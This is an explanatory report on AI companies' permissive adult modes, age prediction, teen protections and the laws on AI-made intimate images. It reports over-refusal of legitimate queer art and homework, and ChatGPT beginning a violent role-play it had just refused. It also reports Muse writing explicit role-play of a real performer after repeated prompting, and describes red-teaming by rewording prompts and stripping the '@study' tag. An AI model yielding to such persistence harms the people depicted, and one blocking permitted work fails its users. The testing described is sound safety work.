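The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether X submitted the required risk report before releasing them (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome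 as undecided.

Canada's privacy commissioner has preliminarily found that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in adequate safeguards from the start, according to InternetUA. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the newer restrictions worked.

Regulators may be able to get data that researchers can't. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data through the official route for studying risks on large platforms, and X refused. The Commission has ordered X to keep all internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026, according to Belga News Agency's *European Commission investigates Grok over sexual AI images*. If those records include refused requests, regulators could see who was already trying to make such pictures before 31 December and who began only afterwards.

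## ChatGPT's adult and teen modes

xAI released "Spicy" with an age prompt that a child could tap through. OpenAI instead spent almost two years considering a permissive mode for ChatGPT and built a system to estimate users' ages, then shelved the mode. The age system is still in use and now places teenagers in a stricter version of the product.

OpenAI never launched the adult mode, so its history provides no evidence of what users would have asked for in it or whether it would have changed their behaviour. It does show why a company might hesitate to offer such a mode.

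### From "grown-up mode" to an indefinite delay

OpenAI said in its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, that it was looking into whether its models could responsibly produce "NSFW" material for users who were old enough, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*. In February 2025, OpenAI added a passage about users' support for a "grown-up mode", which a user copied into the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*. The passage covers both erotica and gore, and applies to ChatGPT and to applications that other developers build on OpenAI's models.

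OpenAI had said only that it was exploring the idea, but Slashdot's headline called the mode new, as if people could already use it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT's adult mode on X in October 2025. He wrote that the company was confident it could restrict sexually explicit conversations to adults, and wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI planned to launch the mode that December, then delayed it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, it postponed the launch again to work on things that mattered to more users.

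On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The company told the newspaper that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. People inside OpenAI had also discussed scrapping the project entirely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

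ChatGPT's adult mode still appears to be on hold. In November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* described one experience for adults and another for teenagers, but no separate adult mode. OpenAI also does not let Dots, its personal agents, hold sexual conversations, according to an October article by the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, *A Muse-zal lehet lucskos témákról is beszélgetni*. This evidence is indirect, because a help page about age prediction need not list every feature.

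### The arguments over adult mode

The main argument for an adult mode is that ordinary ChatGPT refuses harmless requests from adults. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said that people should be able to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that no single set of standards could please everyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. A separate mode would provide erotica to adults who want it without changing the product for everyone else.

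Some users wanted that. In *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content, despite Altman's announcement. ChatGPT's answer is poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, but the post shows how announcing a mode can make existing refusals seem like a broken promise.

Most of what is known about the opposition comes from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight outside experts, unanimously objected when the company briefed it in January 2026. The members warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. OpenAI had already told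 the council it planned to go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

Those deaths happened without an adult mode, so refusing erotica does not prevent dependence. The disagreement is over how much more dependence sexual content would cause. Users' anger when Replika removed erotic role-play suggests that some become attached to companions that offer it, but not that the erotica caused the attachment.

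OpenAI staff also worried that users would move towards increasingly extreme content, according to the same Wall Street Journal report. A launch could have tested this prediction about users' behaviour. Their other concerns included compulsive use and the loss of real relationships.

The objection most relevant to misuse was about moderation. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers had trouble getting models trained to avoid sexual content to produce it reliably. When the engineers used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI also struggled to allow erotica while blocking scenes of abuse or sex without consent.

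These reports make spillover from erotica a more realistic concern than the experiments on insecure code do, but they do not describe the training data. If the data already contained scenes of abuse, the models may simply have learned to reproduce them. The remedy would then be cleaner data, and the reports would not show that training on consensual erotica makes a model more willing to write about abuse.

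OpenAI planned to avoid some of Grok's problems by launching adult mode with text only. An OpenAI spokesperson described the planned output as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A text-only mode could not make a fake nude, but it could still write a sexual story about a real person.

Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Wall Street Journal, but some investors also objected, telling OpenAI that the likely gain was too small to justify the risk to its reputation. The press reports don't establish which objection was decisive.

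### How age prediction sets the default

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction worldwide in January 2026 as it prepared to allow adult content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). The system classifies accounts rather than messages. It estimates whether the account holder is under 18 from their stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how they use it. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI says it applies the safer experience when it is unsure of the user's age or lacks information.

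If the age-prediction system decides that an account probably belongs to a minor, ChatGPT by default limits graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role-play, among other things. An adult can remove the limits by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. The prediction can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT without these limits for months may then have to prove their age.

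At one point, OpenAI's age-classification system classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10% of all users, which is a different measure. OpenAI responded that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so with a 12% error rate it would treat about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI could reduce that number by restricting accounts on weaker evidence that the user is a minor, but it would then restrict more adults by mistake.

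The table shows how this trade-off might look with 100 million minors and 900 million adults. Only the 12% rate and the number of minors come from the press reports. The total is close to the billion weekly users that OpenAI claimed in September 2026. The other error rates are invented, based on the assumptions that the system gives each account a score, that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that a 12% error rate for minors corresponds to a 5% rate for adults.

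| Threshold for restricting an account | Minors treated as adults | Adults restricted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25 million (25%) | 14 million (1.6%) |
| Reported error rate for minors | 12 million (12%) | 45 million (5%) |
| Strict | 5 million (5%) | 108 million (12%) |
| Very strict | 1 million (1%) | 280 million (31%) |

Moving from the reported rate to the strict threshold protects seven million more minors and restricts 63 million more adults, or nine adults for each minor. The next step restricts 43 more adults for each additional minor it protects. Because adults greatly outnumber minors, more than half of the accounts restricted at the strict threshold would belong to adults, even though the system would classify 88% of adults correctly.

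The best threshold for classifying a user as an adult depends on what the adult setting allows. If ChatGPT has no adult mode, a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the ordinary version, which still limits erotica. If it has one, the same mistake could give them access to explicit chats, so OpenAI would have more reason to choose a strict threshold. Adults would then have to prove their age more often, even if they never wanted erotica.

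Many of the 12 million might never have turned the mode on, so the figure does not measure how many minors would have seen erotica. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's app code, where the project was called "Citron Mode", pointed to age verification for users aged 18 and over. If OpenAI had required everyone to pass a separate age check before entering, a wrong age prediction alone would not have let a minor in.

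Adults wrongly placed in the teen setting have complained that verification invades their privacy, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Some adults may still put up with the restrictions rather than verify their age.

### What ChatGPT for Teens changed

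On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI's rules for under-18s also forbid first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it is not graphic.

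ChatGPT's teen mode uses the same app as ordinary ChatGPT, with extra settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested it and published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They used accounts registered to people aged 13 to 17 and repeated the same prompts where possible.

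ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play both before and after the launch, so these tests could not show any improvement. The limits on violence were weaker. In one test, ChatGPT said it would not role-play someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. It also engaged in some romantic role-play when testers left the romance implicit. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the partner.

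Other results moved in different directions. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. The table compares replies to those prompts and to requests to complete homework.

| What testers measured | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reply named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
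| Reply gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Reply suggested involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| ChatGPT completed the homework with Study mode off | About 80% | 100% |

Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats default to Study mode, a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. ChatGPT does this by adding "@study" to the message, which a teenager can delete. When testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every homework assignment. With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder about it in 91% of the tests but still completed the homework every time. The testers were trying to get answers, so these figures show how easy the restrictions are to avoid, not how many teenagers avoid them.

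Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, said the new version was not "acting that differently" from the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The underlying model may have changed between the two test periods, so the differences cannot all be attributed to the launch. Both versions tested were for teenagers, so to measure how much the teen setting reduces harmful replies, testers would need to send the same prompts from adult accounts at the same time.

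A separate test checked whether age prediction would catch teenagers who lie about their age. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as middle school, puberty and locker combinations. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT repeated this age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen setting.

This result is consistent with the 12% error rate, because the test used a few new accounts and OpenAI's system also uses an account's activity over time. The test shows that the model's reply can include a user's age while the separate system that sets the restrictions still classifies that person as an adult. A parent who saw the reply could wrongly assume that the protections were on.

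### What parents hear about

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about serious risks. An earlier study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), found that these alerts covered only some kinds of harmful request. The researchers used Claude to write questions in the style of children, then reworded each up to 15 times to find versions that drew inappropriate replies. People entered these prompts through a simulated child's account and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts.

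Prompts about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes triggered alerts to parents, but prompts about invasions of privacy, fraud, hate speech and malware never did. Many requests in the second group would harm someone other than the teenager, so a parent might learn that a teenager had asked about self-harm but not that they had tried to defraud someone. The alerts therefore do little to deter teenagers from using ChatGPT to harm other people.

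ChatGPT rarely gave inappropriate answers, but it gave some on health and pornography. It also blocked harmless questions about anatomy homework, history that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. Parents were not notified of these mistakes. Ersoz and colleagues compared different models but did not report a comparison with the parental controls turned off, so their results don't measure how much the controls contributed. The AI-written test questions may also differ from what children type.

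Common Sense Media's later tests suggest that the alerts were unreliable even for the harms they were meant to cover. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new linked accounts, for up to an hour each, and received no alerts. In weeks of testing on other accounts, they received four. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others for longer.

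### Muse and permissiveness without a named mode

Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent that can manage email and calendars, launched in September 2026. On 12 October, WIRED's Reece Rogers reported that Muse had written explicit sexual messages on request. *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026) reports that Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts told WIRED that adults could choose to have such conversations and that the company did not block legal adult behaviour. Muse's terms require users to be at least 18 and forbid intimate images made or shared without consent.

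Neither 林's article nor PCWPlus's account of the WIRED report mentions a named mode, a switch or an opt-in for sexual conversation. Meta's statement, as PCWPlus relays it, refers only to the age limit. Muse therefore seems to have allowed such conversations in its ordinary setting, though the accounts may have omitted a separate setting for them.

Meta gave users detailed control over other risks. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can give Muse read-only access to a service, or limit its access to one task or period. Muse needs the user's approval for sensitive actions. Meta's executives said they had tried not to ask for approval too often, because people might start approving requests without thinking, much as they may stop noticing repeated warnings.

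Critics have raised two objections to Muse's sexual conversations. PCWPlus quotes Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, who accused Meta of putting dependence and heavy use ahead of safety. Calli Schroeder of EPIC warned that someone who broke into an account could use the chats for blackmail. Blackmail is a risk even if every request is legal and every user is an adult.

Conversations about real people come closer to misuse. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes an adult performer who posed as one of her own fans and asked Muse to role-play as her. Muse initially refused to portray her as agreeing to everything and replied that her professional work did not show what she would consent to. After more prompting, it produced an explicit role-play with a version of her. This is a single test, but it shows that a product can sexualise a real person without a mode named "Spicy"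 or "adult".

In October 2026, Grok tried to steer sexual conversations towards milder subjects, according to PCWPlus. For sexual text chat, Grok may therefore have been less permissive than Muse, even though the modes in their menus suggested the opposite. Rules that covered only named adult modes would miss products like Muse and could give companies a reason to avoid labelling a mode as adult.

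The comparison cannot show whether a named mode leads people to ask for more. Muse, Grok and ChatGPT differ in their models, users and purposes, and Meta has published no figures on sexual requests. Muse, like X's image editing, seems to have no stricter mode for comparison.

Meta could use WIRED's report to investigate this. Many existing Muse users probably did not know that it would write sexual messages until they read about it. Meta could check whether those users made more sexual requests after 12 October, and whether more of the requests involved real people. It would have to exclude new users, since the publicity may have attracted people who wanted such conversations. A rise among existing users would suggest that learning what a product allows changes what people ask for, even when the permission has no name.

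## Design choices and legal rules

OpenAI shelved its permissive mode, while Meta let adults have sexual conversations with Muse without creating such a mode. A company could also build a mode that unlocks only legal adult content. The first argument for doing so is that ordinary filters disadvantage the people they block.

### What ordinary filters block

*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) reports on a five-week study in which 13 queer artists in the United States used GPT-4 and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. The researchers logged what the artists typed and discussed it with them in weekly workshops. DALL-E 3's filter rejected 401 of 2,092 image prompts, or 19%.

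Much of the blocked work was plainly legitimate. One artist asked for Oedipus and the sphinx in the style of the symbolist painter Gustave Moreau and got a picture only on the third try with the same prompt. GPT-4 refused to make another artist's homoerotic poems more explicit. The image filter tended to reject prompts with the word "female" and accept those with "male". It also rejected "cop" and "police" from one artist but then accepted "police officer".

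One artist argued that erotic poetry teaches people things that the dominant culture may not tell them. Another said that when you block the erotic, "you also block off a huge portion of existence". A filter that treats a gay love poem as unsafe protects nobody in particular and restricts people whose work has often been censored. Taylor and colleagues suggest that companies let users opt in to reduced moderation, as some search engines and social networks do for sensitive content.

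The 19% rejection rate is not typical, because most of the artists seemed mainly interested in testing or breaking the models, and 1,499 of the 2,092 attempts used a prompt that came up more than once. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the filter treated queer artists worse than anyone else who typed the same words. The models date from 2023. Still, a few clear examples are enough to establish that filters blocked legitimate work.

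One artist entered the word "intimacy" 24 times. The filter rejected five attempts, and none of the pictures from the other attempts showed a same-sex couple. A switch to loosen the filter might have allowed the five rejected attempts, but it would not have changed what the model generated.

An opt-in setting could also make misuse easier to spot. The artists got around the filter by repeating prompts, rewording them or naming gay artists whose style they wanted. In a company's logs, these attempts look much like attempts to make a fake nude. If artists could turn on a setting instead, the remaining attempts to evade the filter would be a better sign of misuse.

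### The people depicted have no say

Users who opt in to a permissive mode consent to what they will see, but they cannot consent for a colleague whose photograph they upload. The comparison with search engines fails on this point because a search setting only affects which existing material appears, while an image generator makes new material about someone.

A permissive-mode switch also makes it easier for a company to hold users responsible. In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user over child sexual abuse material while facing lawsuits over the same problem, according to Techdirt, a technology policy blog. Such lawsuits may deter some people, but they come after the image has been made, and xAI controlled the filters that could have stopped it.

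Taylor and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want moderation to focus on consent and call for policy against harms such as non-consensual intimate imagery. Supporters of user choice and those who want to protect people from being depicted without consent can therefore agree to allow explicit fiction about invented adults.

It is harder to set rules for art about real people. Taylor and colleagues describe a project that used AI to show anti-LGBTQ politicians in drag and raised money for queer causes. The politicians presumably did not consent, but few people would call the pictures sexual abuse. Banning every suggestive picture of a real person could block this satire, while banning only nudity and sex acts would allow both the satire and many of the bikini pictures that spread on X. A user setting cannot settle this, because any harm is to the person depicted, not the user.

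### Choices in designing a mode

A product can have one switch for all permissive content or a separate switch for each category. Separate switches match permissions more closely to what people want, because someone who wants erotica has not asked for gore or hacking advice. They also let a company see which permission caused a change in requests. Research on configurable models suggests that unlocking one named category need not loosen the others much. But a long list of switches confuses people, and developers using Gemini can easily set one filter and overlook the rest. For a consumer product, separate switches for sexual and violent fiction would probably be enough.

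**Default setting.** Leaving the permissive mode off by default should reduce impulsive misuse and limit the damage when an age check mistakes a child for an adult. However, adults then have to find the setting, and some may be embarrassed to turn it on. A restrictive default also hides ordinary gay life from most users if the ordinary mode treats a gay kiss as "sensitive" but not a straight one. A company that leaves the permissive mode off should therefore fix such errors in the ordinary mode rather than rely on users to switch modes.

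A playful name for a permissive mode may attract more customers, and there is only weak evidence that names change what users request. But users can't tell from a name like "Spicy" where the limits are. A name such as "Explicit fiction", with a line stating that the mode covers only invented adults, gives them that information. The drawback is small and mainly commercial, since the plainer name may put off a few people who would have enjoyed the mode.

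A permissive mode can stay on or turn off after each session. Turning it off makes people decide again and protects the next person to use a shared computer. But it would annoy a novelist who works on the same book every day, and people may stop reading a prompt that keeps coming back. One compromise is to keep the mode on within a saved story and off in new conversations. No study appears to have compared these options.

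No setting should unlock child sexual abuse material, detailed weapons instructions or sexual images of real people made without their consent, though Google's guides do not list the last of these among Gemini's fixed protections. The main argument against fixed limits is that some professionals, such as researchers who test whether a model produces illegal material, have good reasons to cross them. A company can give those people supervised access without offering the setting to every user.

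### A switch for explicit fiction

Suppose a chatbot company offers a text-only setting called "Explicit fiction". It is off by default and available to adults who pass an age check. When it is on, the system prompt permits consensual sex scenes between invented adults. The rule on real people has the same wording whether the setting is on or off.

A user turns the setting on and asks for a love scene between Maya and Tom, two architects in Leeds. The chatbot writes it. The user then explains that Maya is really their manager and pastes in some of her messages so the character will sound like her. The chatbot should refuse, just as it would with the setting off, and offer to continue with a character who does not resemble the manager.

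Recognising a real person is the difficult part. A list of celebrities would not include the manager, and blocking every ordinary name would make fiction impossible. The filter has to detect combinations of clues, such as a full name with a workplace, a pasted message or the words "my colleague". It also has to check the whole conversation, because a user could establish the characters first and reveal who Maya is forty messages later.

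Some users will never tell the chatbot that they have the manager in mind, and it will write a scene that only they connect with her. That may still be unpleasant, but a reader could not identify her unless the user added her name. Viewers could identify her at once in a picture made from her photograph. This is a good reason to begin with text, as OpenAI planned to do.

Before launch, the company should send the same requests about real people with explicit mode on and off. If the model fulfils 20 out of 1,000 with it off and 50 with it on, the difference is too large to be chance, and explicit mode has weakened a rule it was supposed to leave unchanged. The company should also test scenes about invented adults, because a filter that refuses every character with a surname would pass the first test but block novelists' legitimate requests.

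This design prevents people from getting explicit writing about themselves. The company could allow such writing if it had a reliable way to confirm that the user is the person described.

### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

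Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The same applies to child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if two conditions are met:

- its design, training, capabilities or "user-facing functionalities" make such output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification;
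- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The ban therefore applies to the tool, but whether a tool is banned depends partly on its output. A preset is a user-facing functionality, so a preset that regularly adds nudity to pictures of real people would be hard to defend. The law sets no default for permissive modes. Checking the user's age would not satisfy it, because it requires the consent of the person depicted. A company that sells a tool for making intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and prove that consent.

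The fiction setting described above should be compatible with the ban, which leaves nude material lawful if it does not depict identifiable people. The law is also narrower than many victims of the Grok episode might expect, because it covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity but not partial nudity that shows neither. Many pictures of women in bikinis would therefore fall outside it, though one that exposed the buttocks might not. The law does not seem to cover written sexual role-play about a real person either.

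The ban on using such systems also appears not to apply to most private users, because it covers "deployers", a term that the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. However, someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home may still break national criminal law.

The standard for an adequate safeguard remains uncertain. The Parliament and Council list refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures. They expect the measures to match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

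Laws against tools can also be too broad. Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI has sued to block it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who thinks people should shun both nudification apps and Grok's undressing feature, argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

### Rules on defaults, images and removal

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closest to regulating a default setting. They explain how online platforms can meet their duties to children under the Digital Services Act. They recommend that minors' accounts be private by default and that AI chatbots built into a platform not switch on automatically for minors. They also recommend effective age verification for pornography. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the Act. They probably apply more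 clearly to a chatbot inside a social network than to one offered as a separate service.

British law covers users, tools and platforms separately. Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026) explains that in England and Wales it is an offence to create or solicit an intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. This offence applies whichever mode the user chose. New offences also apply to people who make or supply nudification tools, according to the Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce users' exposure to illegal content, the duty at issue in Ofcom's investigation of X. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) reports that on 2 December the government asked for evidence on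 whether it should do more.

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove an image and its copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Hays Post, *FTC*, 2026). If a platform does not, the person depicted can report it to the FTC (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The removal duty begins after someone has shared the image, so it does not govern which modes an AI company offers.

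| Rule | What it governs | Main consequence for a permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Tool, judged partly by its output | The mode needs safeguards against intimate images of real people |
| Commission guidelines on minors | Default and age check | Built-in chatbots should start switched off for minors |
| Offence of creating or soliciting images (England and Wales) | Output | The user is liable in any mode |
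| UK offences on nudification tools | Tool | Makers and suppliers can be liable |
| UK Online Safety Act | Output on platforms, and age checks for pornography | Platforms must deal with illegal images and keep children from pornography |
| US Take It Down Act | Output after publication | Platforms must remove images on request |

None of these rules requires a company to keep a permissive mode off for adults or regulates what the company calls it.

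### Whether the rules reduce abuse

The best available study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), examined three forums where people share or request sexual deepfakes. It found no reduction in this activity after a new US law, the Take It Down Act. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, when the president had already indicated that he would sign it. A week later, the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed after a service provider cut it off. The study treated the two events as one shock.

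For each deepfake category, the researchers combined other pornographic categories on the same forum into a mixture that had followed the same trend before the shock. They used this mixture to estimate how many posts the deepfake category would have had without the shock. To judge whether a gap between the actual and estimated number of posts could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for the comparison categories and ranked the results.

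| Forum and category | Average weekly posts above or below the estimate | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Website A and the AI-generated category on Website B also gained more new contributors than expected. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

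The fall in celebrity posts and the small rise in fakes on Website B were not statistically significant, so activity did not rise everywhere. But none of the forums showed the sustained drop that a strong deterrent should have produced.

It is less clear that the law and the closure caused the increases. Posts on Website A began to outpace the comparison posts in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. AI image tools were also improving at the time, which would have increased deepfakes without affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison. The law and the closure may also have had opposite effects, which the method cannot separate.

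Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved between sites, but they did not follow individual users. Their figures suggest that movement may not explain the whole increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the weekly increase on Website A alone was more than five times that average. However, MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, and its posts may not be comparable with those on a forum.

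The study also measured the effect of announcing a law more than the effect of enforcing it, because its data end in September 2025 and platforms did not have to comply with the removal rules until May 2026. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. Even full enforcement might have little effect on some of these forums. Website A does not appear to honour removal requests, and threads on 4chan often disappear within days, before anyone could act on a request.

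These results are therefore weak evidence about rules for mainstream AI products. People who post on a deepfake forum have already gone looking for the material, while many of those who asked Grok for bikini pictures probably had not. xAI also has assets, staff and customers that a regulator can reach, and the number of these pictures on X fell after the company restricted access.

The EU ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects. Counting abusive images will not be enough to judge it. The IWF, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. People may have made more, the charity may have become better at finding them, or both.

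### What companies could publish

Companies already hold most of the data needed to judge their permissive modes. They could publish the following figures for each mode without releasing anyone's conversations.

| Figure | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users and requests in each mode | How many people keep the default | Heavy users can dominate the requests |
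| Misuse requests per user, including refused ones | Whether people ask for more misuse | The classifier may miss new wording |
| Compliance rate for each kind of misuse | Whether the safeguards work | An average can hide a weak category |
| Share of legitimate requests refused | What the filters cost artists and other users | Judges may disagree about what is legitimate |
| Complaints from people depicted, and response times | Harm that the filters missed | Many victims never learn that an image exists |

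Companies need to report the number of misuse requests, the percentage fulfilled and the number of harmful outputs together. In a hypothetical example, a product receives 20,000 misuse requests a month and fulfils 5% of them, producing 1,000 harmful outputs. After the company launches a new mode and improves its filters, misuse requests double to 40,000, but the product fulfils only 2%, so harmful outputs fall to 800. If the company published only the number of harmful outputs, it could announce a 20% improvement without disclosing that misuse requests had doubled.

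A company that changes a default should report the same figures for several weeks before and after the change. It should also avoid replacing the model on the same day. Google made both changes at once when it turned off Gemini's filters by default. A company that has to make both changes together could keep a small random group of users on the old default for a while.

Real traffic is not enough to measure compliance rates, because people change what they ask for when a filter becomes stricter. The company should also run a fixed set of test requests in every mode. An outside auditor could keep some of these requests secret, so that the company could not train its model to refuse those exact requests and little else.

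Companies have a reason not to volunteer data on misuse: one that looks carefully will find more of it than a competitor that barely looks, and may therefore appear more dangerous. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every company to use the same definitions and tests. In the EU, companies whose products could foreseeably make intimate images of real people already need evidence that their safeguards work. In its forthcoming guidelines, the Commission could ask for separate evidence for each mode, including any preset that adds instructions the user did not write.
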